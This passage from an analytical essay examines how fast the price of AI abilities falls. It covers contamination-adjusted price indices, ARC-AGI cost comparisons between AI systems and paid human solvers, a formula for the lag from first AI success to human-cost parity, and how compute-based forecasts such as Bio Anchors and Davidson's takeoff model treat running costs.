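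Another technique, called mixture of experts, divides a model into parts and uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, about one eighteenth. Other improvements use the chips more efficiently without changing the model. For instance, a small model can predict the next few words and a large one can check them all at once.

Falling prices can also mean thinner profit margins. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, the downloadable kind whose prices competition keeps close to cost. When those prices fall, the cost has probably fallen too. Dividing out a separate estimate that hardware costs drop about 30% a year leaves the contribution of better algorithms, a term that here covers everything from training data to model design. Their published figures give this breakdown, in which the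 three factors multiply to the total:

| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Practice mathematics examination |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Thinner margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| **Total fall per year** | **5.3** | **11.7** |

On a logarithmic scale, which makes the shares add up, algorithms account for about 70% of the price fall on the science test and about half on the mathematics test. Thinner margins account for 9% and 37%, respectively. These shares are rough, because the interval for open-weight models on the mathematics test runs from 1.9-fold to 11.3-fold. Companies that keep their models private may also have better unpublished techniques, so some of what looks like thinner margins may be better technology.

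Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, attributes almost all of the decline to software and model design and almost none to hardware. The calculation attributes to technology any decline that the measured inputs can't explain, so it probably counts cuts in profit as technical progress. Du's examples show how large such cuts can be. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, and in early 2025 DeepSeek released R1 at 55 cents, 96% less. Du argues that no company could have sold reasoning at that price if it were inherently expensive, and DeepSeek's hardware costs, which were far below its list prices, support the argument.

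The distinction matters to a forecaster because competition stops lowering prices when they reach cost, while technical progress can continue to lower them, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues pointed out in an earlier analysis. If a company with a 70% margin gave up all its profit, its price would fall 3.3-fold. At 13-fold a year, that is less than six months of progress.

Part of the measured fall may also come from subsidies, and that part would reverse if the subsidies ended. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that providers with spare capacity have been selling below cost to win customers, and compares this with the early years of deregulated electricity markets.

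### Cheaper abilities, more expensive frontier models

While a given ability gets cheaper over time, using the best available model has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the current record holder on each of their three tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

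Suppose the price of any fixed ability falls 10-fold a year, and each year's best model costs three times as much per task as the previous year's best did when it was new:

| Ability | Cost per task in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available in year 1 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Best available in year 2 | Not available | $3.00 | $0.30 |
| Best available in year 3 | Not available | Not available | $9.00 |

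Over two years in the same market, costs fall 100-fold for a company that is satisfied with the year 1 ability but rise 9-fold for one that always buys the best model.

The rise comes mostly from larger models and longer reasoning, not from a steady increase in token prices. At a mix of three input tokens to one output token, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in 2023, GPT-4o cost $7.50 in 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2 costs $16. Du likewise found no clear trend in flagship prices.

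On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending, and models below a fixed price improved more slowly. Spending made much less difference on the mathematics and software tests. In mathematics, a 10-cent model scored about the same as a $1 model had three months earlier. The 3-fold to 18-fold range is also uncertain, because only five to seven models set a record on each test.

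A more expensive frontier model doesn't always have a higher cost ratio, because it may also do longer jobs that people would be paid more to do. The dispute over Ord's hourly rates showed this.

### Is the cost of running AI a lasting burden?

Ord has also argued that running costs will hold back AI progress for a long time. Developers increasingly improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Ord thinks this helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which raise the cost of every task.

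Replying in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agreed that new abilities are often expensive to run at first but doubted that they stay expensive. Ord's cost analysis included only models that were among the best when they came out, so it couldn't show how much cheaper the same work became later.

His main example is FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025 GPT-5.2, on a low reasoning setting, needed about 5 million. The total cost fell about 3-fold in those eight months, or a little over 5-fold a year. Since the number of tokens fell almost 9-fold, each token must have cost nearly three times as much, so a price series based on cost per token would have shown a rise.

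Denain estimates that the price of a given ability generally falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. If the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complicated economic model cost $50,000 to use for the job, a 10-fold yearly fall would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. With a 5-fold yearly fall, the price would still be $2,000 after two years, which might be more than some employers would pay a person.

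He had several doubts about how long this can last:

- A model probably needs some minimum number of parameters to be good at general, many-step work, however well its developer distils it.
- Heavily distilled models seem more brittle, so they may fail on tasks that differ a little from their training.
- Distilled models do unusually well on standard tests, which may make the measured fall look faster than the real one.

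He also thought Epoch AI's earlier per-token estimates were poor evidence for his argument, because they don't account for the long outputs of reasoning models and are probably vulnerable to contamination. A test is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. A small model trained on the answers can reach the chosen score without having the ability the score is meant to measure. The measured price then falls sharply, but a customer who gives the small model a new problem doesn't get the same quality for less money.

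### Token and chip prices in 2026

Later work suggests that contamination has a large effect on these estimates. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with 4,605 test scores to estimate how the price per token changed for models of equal ability between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu could check nine of the tests that link older models to newer ones, and six behaved differently for models released at different times, as contaminated tests would. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated annual price fall from 59% to 32% under one method and from 40% to 29% under Zhu's preferred one. A contaminated test can therefore rank models correctly but exaggerate how much better the new ones are.

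Zhu's preferred estimate, which includes every test, is that prices fall about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. That is about a 1.7-fold fall, far below Roodman and Bye's 13-fold. The estimates differ partly because Zhu's index covers all the models on sale, including expensive ones, whereas Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest. But even when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a set level of ability, its price fell 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. Zhu also measures the price of tokens, and the FrontierMath example shows that the cost of a task can fall while tokens get more expensive.

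The result depends on how heavily each model is weighted. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found a 7-fold fall, or more than 20-fold when heavily used models got more weight. Zhu also looked for a fall in the cost of completed tasks and couldn't establish one. But the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, applied to all earlier months, and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest. Zhu concludes that these data can't test the 13-fold estimate.

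Almost all of the price fall that Zhu measured came from new models. The price of a model already on sale fell only about 7% a year, and half of the total change happened in two months, February and September 2025, when the index first included models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. An employer who builds a system around one model and never replaces it would save very little. Switching also costs money, since someone has to test the new model on the company's work.

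Zhu's index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. Seven months is a short period for prices that move in jumps, though, and other evidence from the same year suggests that costs fell. In August, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* put the cost per task for a given level of ability at about a thirtieth of its level a year earlier, and described the decline as accelerating. The cheap GPT-5.6 Luna result is also from mid-2026. Cheap models may be doing more with fewer tokens while list prices stay flat, which would be consistent with both the flat index and the lower cost per task.

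Chips are a weaker source of savings than they were. The estimate that hardware costs drop 30% a year dates from 2024. Memory has since risen from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63%, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (May 2026). In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. If hardware stopped getting cheaper, the 5.3-fold yearly fall in price on GPQA Diamond would shrink to about 3.7-fold. If chip rents rose by half in a year, it would shrink to about 2.5-fold.

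## How long does it take to get from first achievement to cost parity?

The parity lag is the time between the first AI system that can do a task at any cost and the first that does it at human cost. Suppose the first system costs C, a person costs H, and the price of the ability falls k-fold each year. After t years the AI costs C/kᵗ, which equals H when kᵗ = C/H. Taking logarithms gives

lag = ln(C/H) / ln(k) years

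In Denain's example from Epoch AI, an AI copies the web interface of an economic model for $50,000. If a programmer would do the job for $2,400 (three eight-hour days at $100 an hour), the AI starts at about 21 times the human cost. It reaches cost parity 1.3 years later if its price falls 10-fold a year, 1.9 years later at 5-fold and 2.8 years later at 3-fold.

If C is already below H, there is no lag. That was true of GPT-6 Astra's physics calculations and of the typical successful run in METR's data. The lag is long only if the first success is unusually expensive.

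Because the formula uses logarithms, errors in C and H have a fairly small effect on the estimate. If the first system cost $100,000 instead of $50,000, parity would come about four months later with costs falling 10-fold a year, and about eight months later with costs falling 3-fold a year. An error in k matters more, and published estimates of k differ widely.

### Costs that don't fall

Some of the cost of using AI, such as checking its work or connecting it to a company's systems, hardly falls when tokens get cheaper. If this fixed part is F, the AI reaches parity when C/kᵗ + F = H, so

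lag = ln(C/(H − F)) / ln(k) years

Suppose reviewing the interface and connecting it to the firm's data costs $1,200. That leaves $1,200 for running the AI.

| Yearly fall in price | Lag with no fixed cost | Lag with F = $1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 5-fold | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.8 years | 3.4 years |

A fixed cost F equal to half the human cost H delays parity by only a few months. Each further halving of the money left for the AI adds the same few months, so the delay becomes long only when F is close to H. If F is at least H, parity never comes, even if the AI is free.

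On GDPval's office tasks, reviewing GPT-4o's work and redoing its failures cost more than giving the whole job to an expert. With GPT-5, the total fell below the expert's cost because the model succeeded more often. A forecaster who tracks only prices would miss that a higher success rate can also bring parity.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires "unaided" machines, so F in an HLMI forecast should include only costs that don't involve human help, such as the cost of a robot's body.

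### What o3 cost in December 2024

The best-documented case of an expensive first success comes from ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few input grids, each paired with the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, and most people find them much easier than AI systems did at the time. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the tests.

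ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported results for a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps off the public internet. OpenAI asked for the model to be tested at two levels of spending. It scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computing.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the larger setting cost, because o3 had no public price. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) noted that the smaller setting cost $6,677 on a public set of 400 puzzles, or about $17 each. Multiplying by 172 gives about $2,900, close to the roughly $3,000 that Gundlach and colleagues use. ARC Prize later recalculated the cost using the prices of two other OpenAI models, first o1-pro and then o3-pro. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced a harder set of puzzles, put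 the larger setting at $20,000.

ARC Prize was more definite about what people cost. It had paid people to solve the puzzles and put the cost at roughly $5 per puzzle. The table shows the formula's lag for each estimate of o3's cost, with H at $5.

| Estimate of o3's cost per puzzle | Multiple of the human cost | Lag at 10-fold a year | Lag at 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,900 (December 2024 price × 172) | 580 | 2.8 years | 4.0 years |
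| $4,560 (o3-pro prices) | 912 | 3.0 years | 4.2 years |
| $20,000 (*ARC-AGI-2*) | 4,000 | 3.6 years | 5.2 years |

The human cost is uncertain too. In March 2025 ARC Prize (2025) reported a cost of $17 a puzzle for its human testers. This was high because it paid people $115 to $150 to turn up, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. ARC Prize thought the true limit was probably $2 to $5, and the timings support this lower range. In the *ARC-AGI-2* tests, people who solved a puzzle took a median of 2.2 minutes, which costs $1.72 at the average hourly cost of a private-sector employee in the United States. If AI costs fall 10-fold a year, using $17 instead of $5 would shorten the lag by about six months.

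### How long it took

The first published match for o3's higher score, 87.5%, came 11 months later, in November 2025, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview. Gemini 3 Pro, a cheaper model, scored 75%. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) gives both models' costs, but Deep Think's is presumed because Google hadn't published a price.

| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost ratio, with a person at $5 |
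|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 | 0.1 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 912 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview | November 2025 | 87.5% | $44 | 8.9 |

At the lower score, AI was ten times cheaper than a person in less than 11 months, so it had passed parity before then. The formula gives about nine months if costs fall 10-fold a year and a year if they fall 5-fold, so its estimates were reasonably good.

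It did badly at the higher score. The cost fell about 100-fold in 11 months, and the remaining nine-fold gap closed by August 2026 at the latest. That month a new version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. If its price was the same 87 cents per million output tokens that DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro, it would have had to write more than five million tokens per puzzle to cost $5. In the larger run, o3 wrote about 56,000 tokens per sample, so a model making two attempts would write far fewer than that.

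The lag was therefore at most 20 months, while the formula gave about three years or more. To fall from $4,560 to $5 in that time, the cost must have dropped at least 60-fold a year. In 2024, ARC Prize correctly advised people to plan for such abilities to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

Part of the fall in price may not be real, however. In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) said it believed that models were overfitting to its first two sets of puzzles, by accident or on purpose. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour for each number, although its instructions didn't mention ARC or colours. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training, but ARC Prize couldn't tell how much this helped. The o3 preview had a similar advantage, since OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles. If the later models had the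 larger advantage, the price of solving unfamiliar puzzles fell by less than 100-fold.

### ARC Prize's own cost limits

ARC Prize has limited spending since it opened its public leaderboard in 2024. It reasoned that anyone with a data centre could solve the puzzles by trying huge numbers of possible rules, and that this would be little evidence of intelligence. A run can cost at most $10,000. The smaller o3 run cost $2,680 and qualified, while the larger one cost $456,000, about 45 times the limit.

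For 100 puzzles, $10,000 allows $100 each, or 20 times what ARC Prize said a person costs. A limit like this also limits the time from first achievement to parity. A system that scores 85% within it would reach parity in at most 1.3 years if its price fell 10-fold a year, or at most 1.9 years if it fell 5-fold. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows AI to cost five times as much as human labour, so a system that only just met that condition would reach parity in a year if its price fell 5-fold a year.

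ARC Prize's contest on Kaggle is much stricter. In 2025 each entry got about $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents a puzzle. To win the $700,000 Grand Prize, an entry had to score 85% at about $2.50 a puzzle, according to the archived rules (ARC Prize, 2025). That is close to the low end of ARC Prize's estimate for people, so the Grand Prize worked much like a cost-parity clause with a number in it. Nobody won, and the best entry scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

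### A second case, from September 2026

ARC Prize's third test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with short turn-based games whose goals and rules the player has to work out by trying things. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That exceeded the $10,000 limit still in ARC Prize's testing policy. The private set has 55 games, so Astra cost about $342 a game.

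ARC Prize had paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. A completed game therefore cost about $17.78, and Astra cost 19 times as much. The formula gives a lag of 1.3 years if the cost falls 10-fold a year, 1.8 years if it falls 5-fold and 2.7 years if it falls 3-fold. On those assumptions, parity would arrive between the end of 2027 and the spring of 2029.

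Parity may come sooner. Four weeks after Astra, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.4%. ARC Prize's list of results gives scores without costs, but on the everyday tasks in *ShellBench*, Sol cost about a sixth as much per attempt as Astra. If that ratio held for the games, Sol would cost about $59 a game, a little over three times the human price. The remaining gap would close in about six months if costs fell 10-fold a year.

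ARC Prize also compares Astra with the energy a player's brain uses. At electricity prices, that energy costs 0.067 cents a game, which would make Astra about 500,000 times more expensive and lengthen the lag to 5.7 years if costs fall 10-fold a year. The comparison doesn't suit a cost-parity clause, because an employer has to pay for a person's time. It is also lopsided, since it counts only electricity for the person but chips, staff and profit for the AI.

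### A lag that developers can choose

The two o3 runs used the same model at the same time and differed only in how much computing OpenAI chose to use. Yet if costs fall 10-fold a year, the lag to cost parity is nine months for the smaller run and three years for the larger. The larger run solved about 12 more puzzles and cost about $453,000 more, or roughly $38,000 for each extra puzzle.

Customers could not buy the performance OpenAI showed in December. The version of o3 released in April 2025 scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the released version was a different model, and that OpenAI didn't offer the level of computing it had used in December. The December run was a demonstration, so its price mainly reflects what a demonstration was worth to OpenAI.

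Suppose that the price of an ability falls steadily and that a developer is willing to spend B on showing it. The developer succeeds on the day the price falls to B, and parity arrives when it falls to H. The lag is then

lag = ln(B/H) / ln(k)

If the developer raises its budget from $10,000 to $100,000 and the price falls 10-fold a year, the first success comes a year earlier and the lag is a year longer, because the date of parity stays the same. If OpenAI had done only the smaller run, the first 87.5% score would probably have been Gemini's in November 2025, at nine times the human cost instead of 912 times, and the puzzles would still have become cheap by August 2026.

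Adding a standard lag to the predicted date of first success can give the wrong date for cost parity if developers become more or less willing to pay for demonstrations. It may be safer to forecast the price itself and use that to estimate when it will fall below H.

Outsiders can also pay to reach an ability early. Poetiq, a company that builds software around other firms' models, had Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers to the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues report that the model's score rose from 31% to 54%, while the cost rose from 81 cents a puzzle to $31. If prices fall 10-fold a year, they would take about 19 months to offset that 38-fold increase.

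Spending more doesn't always produce an early success, though. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 set the record on the games with a score of 1.5%, at a cost of more than $10,000. Astra scored 99.9% for less than twice as much. Astra's cost also hardly depended on how much OpenAI's software let it reason. Its scores in that test ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the cheapest run, at $17,332, used the highest reasoning setting. In a case like this, the lag depends on what the new model happens to cost, and the developer has much less control over the lag.

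Chollet and colleagues think that many problems AI could automate would cost more to automate than society is currently willing to spend. If nobody funds an expensive first attempt at such a problem, the first recorded success comes only once the AI is affordable, and the measured lag is short or zero. Evidence from tasks that companies have chosen to automate will therefore tend to make lags look shorter than they would be if someone had paid for the ability as soon as it was possible.

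### The last task sets the date

The formula applies to one task at a time. For HLMI, which covers every task, it becomes

date of HLMI = the latest, over all tasks, of (year of first success + lag)

The three tasks below have made-up numbers.

| Task | First success | AI's cost then | Person's cost | Yearly fall in price | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a contract | 2025 | $2 | $300 | 10-fold | 2025 |
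| Copying the economic model's interface | 2026 | $50,000 | $2,400 | 10-fold | 2027 |
| Wiring a house | 2028 | $400,000 | $8,000 | 1.25-fold | 2045 |

Two of the three tasks reach parity by 2027, but a world with only these three tasks would not reach HLMI until 2045. Most of the 17-year lag for wiring comes from the assumption that robots get only a fifth cheaper each year. If their price halved every year, the lag would be under six years. A forecast of HLMI therefore depends far more on the price of the physical work that is slowest to reach parity than on the price of tokens.

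Even within a single test, an average score can hide tasks that a system still fails. With 1,024 samples per puzzle, o3 failed about 9% of the public puzzles, and ARC Prize described the ones it failed as straightforward for people. Under an "every task" clause, OpenAI had therefore not yet reached the first milestone at any price, and the time to cost parity on the failed puzzles can't be counted from the date of the 87.5% score.

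### If the price falls more slowly later

The formula treats k as constant, but Roodman and Bye found that it dropped from 75 to 4.7 within two years of a model first reaching a score. If the rate slows smoothly between those two figures, the $50,000 interface reaches $2,400 in about ten months, sooner than it would at a constant 10-fold fall per year. After two years the price has fallen about 350-fold, and if the rate then stays at 4.7-fold per year, each further tenfold reduction takes 18 months. Small gaps would therefore close faster than the formula predicts, and very large ones more slowly.

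The price might also stop falling before it reaches H, if Denain is right that a model needs some minimum size. Such a floor would work like F in the formula. A floor of $100 wouldn't matter for the $2,400 interface, but it would stop an AI from ever competing on price with someone who does a task for $5.

AI Impacts warned early on against confident estimates of this delay, even with hardware getting steadily cheaper, partly because early systems might be slow. A system that cost 1,000 times as much per hour as a person and worked at a tenth of the speed would cost 10,000 times as much per task. If costs fell 10-fold a year, the slowness alone would add a year to the delay.

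If chips had been the only source of savings, at the 30% a year that Gundlach and colleagues assume, the cost of the interface would have taken about eight and a half years to fall from $50,000 to $2,400, instead of between one and three.

The warning still applies to very expensive systems. If AI Impacts' ten-billion-dollar machine is compared with a worker who costs $100,000, the lag is five years if the machine's cost falls 10-fold a year and seven years if it falls 5-fold. At the 1.7-fold annual fall in Zhu's preferred estimate, the lag is almost 22 years. All of these figures assume that the worker's pay stays the same.

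## How do compute-based forecasts treat the cost of running AI?

Researchers can track the price of an ability only once some AI has it. To predict when AI will gain a new ability, forecasters often start from computing power. They estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI that can do human work and how much to run it, then ask when somebody could afford it. In principle this gives a price for an hour of AI work before the AI exists, but the best-known forecasts of this kind concentrate on the cost of training and assume that running the AI will be cheap by the time anyone can train it.

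Both estimates count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The compute for training is a total number of operations, while the compute for running an AI is a rate, in operations per second (FLOP/s).

### A computer as powerful as a brain

The oldest forecasts of this kind were based only on running costs. In an interview with Filan (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced them to Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others in the 1990s. These forecasters estimated the computing power of the human brain, followed the falling price of computers, and expected human-level AI when a computer as powerful as the brain cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. Most of their dates fell between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought these dates were too early because the forecasters underestimated how hard it is to find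 the program that makes such a computer behave like a brain.

Her colleague Joe Carlsmith studied the hardware. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. His main method counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between nerve cells:

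synapses (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × signals per second (0.1 to 1) × operations per signal (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Another method scales up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, whose work computers can partly imitate. It gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ with a simple model of what the retina does, and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ with neural networks that predict its signals. Carlsmith was estimating an amount that would be sufficient, and the minimum could be much lower. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this number is enough but not how few would do.

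At the time, a $10,000 chip called the V100 could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Ten of them would have reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for $100,000, or about $2.30 an hour over five years of constant use, before electricity. On a strict reading of the old forecasts, human-level AI was nearly due, but nobody had the software for it, so the low running cost was no use.

### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated the cost of training transformative AI (TAI), which it defined as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles in two and a half years instead of 25. The method became known as Bio Anchors.

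Her target included cost parity. She told Filan that she pictured a virtual worker who could do remote work "about as well and about as cheaply and quickly" as a person. She thought training such a worker would be enough for a transformation, though perhaps not strictly necessary. But her forecast gives the year when somebody could afford to train the model, and she didn't separately calculate when the worker would become cheap.

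Running cost matters in her forecast mainly because it helps to determine the cost of training. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run on about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain. It could be less capable than a brain, which might save a factor of ten. On the other hand, the things engineers design tend to be worse than their natural equivalents, often by a factor of 100 or more. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and see less detail. Her formula is

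training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its experience. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how many seconds the model must act before it gets useful feedback. P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of episodes of length H that the model needs.

Cotra also derived the number of parameters from F, at about one for every 30 FLOP/s, so an error in the running requirement affects the training requirement twice. With α at 0.8, her central value, a model that needs ten times as much computing to run needs about 63 times as much to train. She was most uncertain about H, which could be anything from one second to several years. That range alone spreads the median training requirement from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations.

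Cotra combined these estimates with three others, based on the information in the human genome, the computing a brain does in one lifetime, and the computing all animal brains did during evolution. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains that the forecast date then depends on two trends. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for training, while cheaper chips and larger budgets increase the computing a developer can buy. The forecast date is when a developer can first buy enough computing to meet the training requirement, and Cotra's median was about 2050.

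### Davidson's requirements for training and running

Davidson added feedback to this framework in 2023. In his model, AI that can do part of AI research speeds up the rest, and AI that raises economic output also raises the money available for chips. His best guess was that training AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. Better algorithms count as extra "effective" computing, so a developer whose algorithms are twice as efficient needs half as many actual operations.

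His summary puts the running requirement at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per copy, and the model's default is about 1.67 × 10¹⁶. A person who works 2,000 hours a year works for 7.2 million seconds. In that time, one copy running at the default rate would perform about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, and training takes about eight trillion times as many.

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* explains why he leaves out the price of performing a task. When he wrote it, an A100 chip rented for $1 an hour and ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Ten of them, at $10 an hour, would match the usual estimate of the brain's computing speed. With chip prices still falling, he expected that once AI could perform a task, it would do so more cheaply than a person.

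That calculation uses the estimate for a brain, which is about a seventeenth of the computing power needed to run the AI in his own model. At the same rental price, the model's 1.67 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have required 167 chips and cost $167 an hour, more than most professionals cost. So 2023 prices didn't show that his AI would be cheaper than a person.

The gap between the compute needed to train the AI and the compute needed to run it gives Davidson's conclusion much stronger support. Suppose a developer can buy 10³⁶ effective operations for $100 billion. Running one copy for an hour takes 1.67 × 10¹⁶ × 3,600, or about 6 × 10¹⁹, operations. At the same price per operation, that costs six millionths of a dollar. Even if the running requirement were a million times higher, the AI would cost $6 an hour. On Davidson's figures, anyone who can afford to train the AI can run it for almost nothing,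 so the parity lag is zero.

### Are there enough copies?

Running costs also limit how many people the AI can replace. If the developer reuses its training computers to run the finished model, the number of copies is

N = T / (t × r)

where T is the number of operations used in training, t is how long training took in seconds, and r is the running requirement. The blog Astral Codex Ten works through a cautious example in which training takes 10³² operations over four months. If the developer then devotes a tenth of the computers to running copies at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each, it can run 100 million of them. With a training requirement of 10³⁶, Davidson gets about ten trillion, or more than 1,000 for every person alive.

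In Davidson's model, automating a task requires AI to produce more than people did. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion equally good ones. The requirement rises if earlier automation has already moved workers into the task. For example, if AI that writes emails frees people to write code, it takes more copies of AI to replace everyone who codes. Even so, Davidson found that a lack of computing power to run AI rarely held automation back.

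His model therefore limits the number of copies that can run but sets no condition on the price of each. He cautioned that demand for chips could push their price back up once AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy. He also noted that the first AI to perform a valuable task might be very expensive to run, in which case he thought it more meaningful to track when automating the task becomes profitable.

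### More thinking in place of more training

The second caveat matters more because Davidson's model also includes the gains from letting an AI think for longer. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which choosing among 100 solutions improved a model's performance in mathematics as much as making it 30 times larger.

A developer with plenty of computing power for running AI could stop training early and make up the difference by using more of it at runtime. Davidson thought this might shrink the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, possibly more. Including this tradeoff moved his best-guess date about five years earlier.

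Using more computing power at run time to make up for a smaller training run also makes each hour of work more expensive. He gives two example exchange rates: a training run 100 times too small needs 100 times as much computing power to run, or a training run ten times too small needs 100 times the thinking time. The table applies both rates to a $100 billion training run. That sum buys fewer operations at earlier dates, when computing is more expensive.

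| Training run smaller by | Cost of an hour's work, if running power rises by the same factor | Cost of an hour's work, if it rises by the square of that factor |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | $0.000006 | $0.000006 |
| 10 times | $0.0006 | $0.006 |
| 100 times | $0.06 | $6 |
| 1,000 times | $6 | $6,000 |
| 10,000 times | $600 | $6 million |

A cost-parity clause makes no difference in the upper rows and starts to matter at a reduction of between 100 and 10,000 times, depending on the exchange rate. A forecaster who relies heavily on this trade-off to get an early date should therefore check what the AI would cost at that date. OpenAI's o3 results from December 2024 show the same kind of trade-off. Using 1,024 samples per puzzle raised the score, but it also raised the cost to hundreds of times what a person charges.

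### From 2053 to 2043

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations, each with settings drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. The median year in which AI could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, compared with 2053 in Bio Anchors, although both used the same range of training requirements. About one simulation in ten reached this point before 2030, and at least one in ten had not reached it by 2100.

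He attributes the ten-year difference to larger training budgets, AI's own contribution to research, and the use of more computing power to run AI in place of some training. Running costs therefore explain only part of it. The comparison also understates the change, because Bio Anchors forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which may be easier to achieve than automating every cognitive task.

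The difference is larger if human-level AI is harder to train. With the training requirement fixed at 10³³ operations, his model brings the date forward from 2043 to 2038. At 10³⁶, the date moves from 2050 to 2044, and at 10³⁹ from 2062 to 2050.

### How the model spreads requirements across tasks

Davidson's model also includes an estimate of the compute needed for AI that can do only some tasks. His best guess was that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would need 10³² operations, a ten-thousandth of the requirement for AI that can do all of them. The model uses a formula to estimate the requirements for other shares of tasks.

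A critic who read the code found that, oddly, raising the estimate for the hardest tasks while leaving the 20% figure alone makes the easiest tasks easier. The code divides the full requirement by powers of a single number, the seventh root of the gap between 20% and 100%. It uses the seventh power to get the requirement for 20% of tasks and the power 9.5 for 5%, so widening the gap lowers the requirement for 5%.

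| Share of tasks AI can do | Full requirement of 10³⁶ | Full requirement of 10³⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7 × 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3.2 × 10³⁰ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² |
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |

In the model, making full automation 1,000 times harder makes the first 5% of tasks about 12 times easier to automate. Investment surges once AI can do 6% of tasks, so the surge arrives about two and a half years earlier. There is no obvious real-world reason for this link, since someone might come to believe that the last tasks need far more training without changing their mind about the first few. When the critic rewrote the formula so that the difficulty of the easiest tasks depends only on the 20% figure, the time from 20% to full automation in the same scenario grew from 8.6 years to 11.

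Davidson defended the assumption by arguing that if requirements are bunched closely together above 20%, they are probably bunched together below it too. That seems a reasonable guess about tasks, but the model applies it as a fixed rule. The code uses the same function for running requirements, so the assumption also affects how many copies can do the easier tasks.

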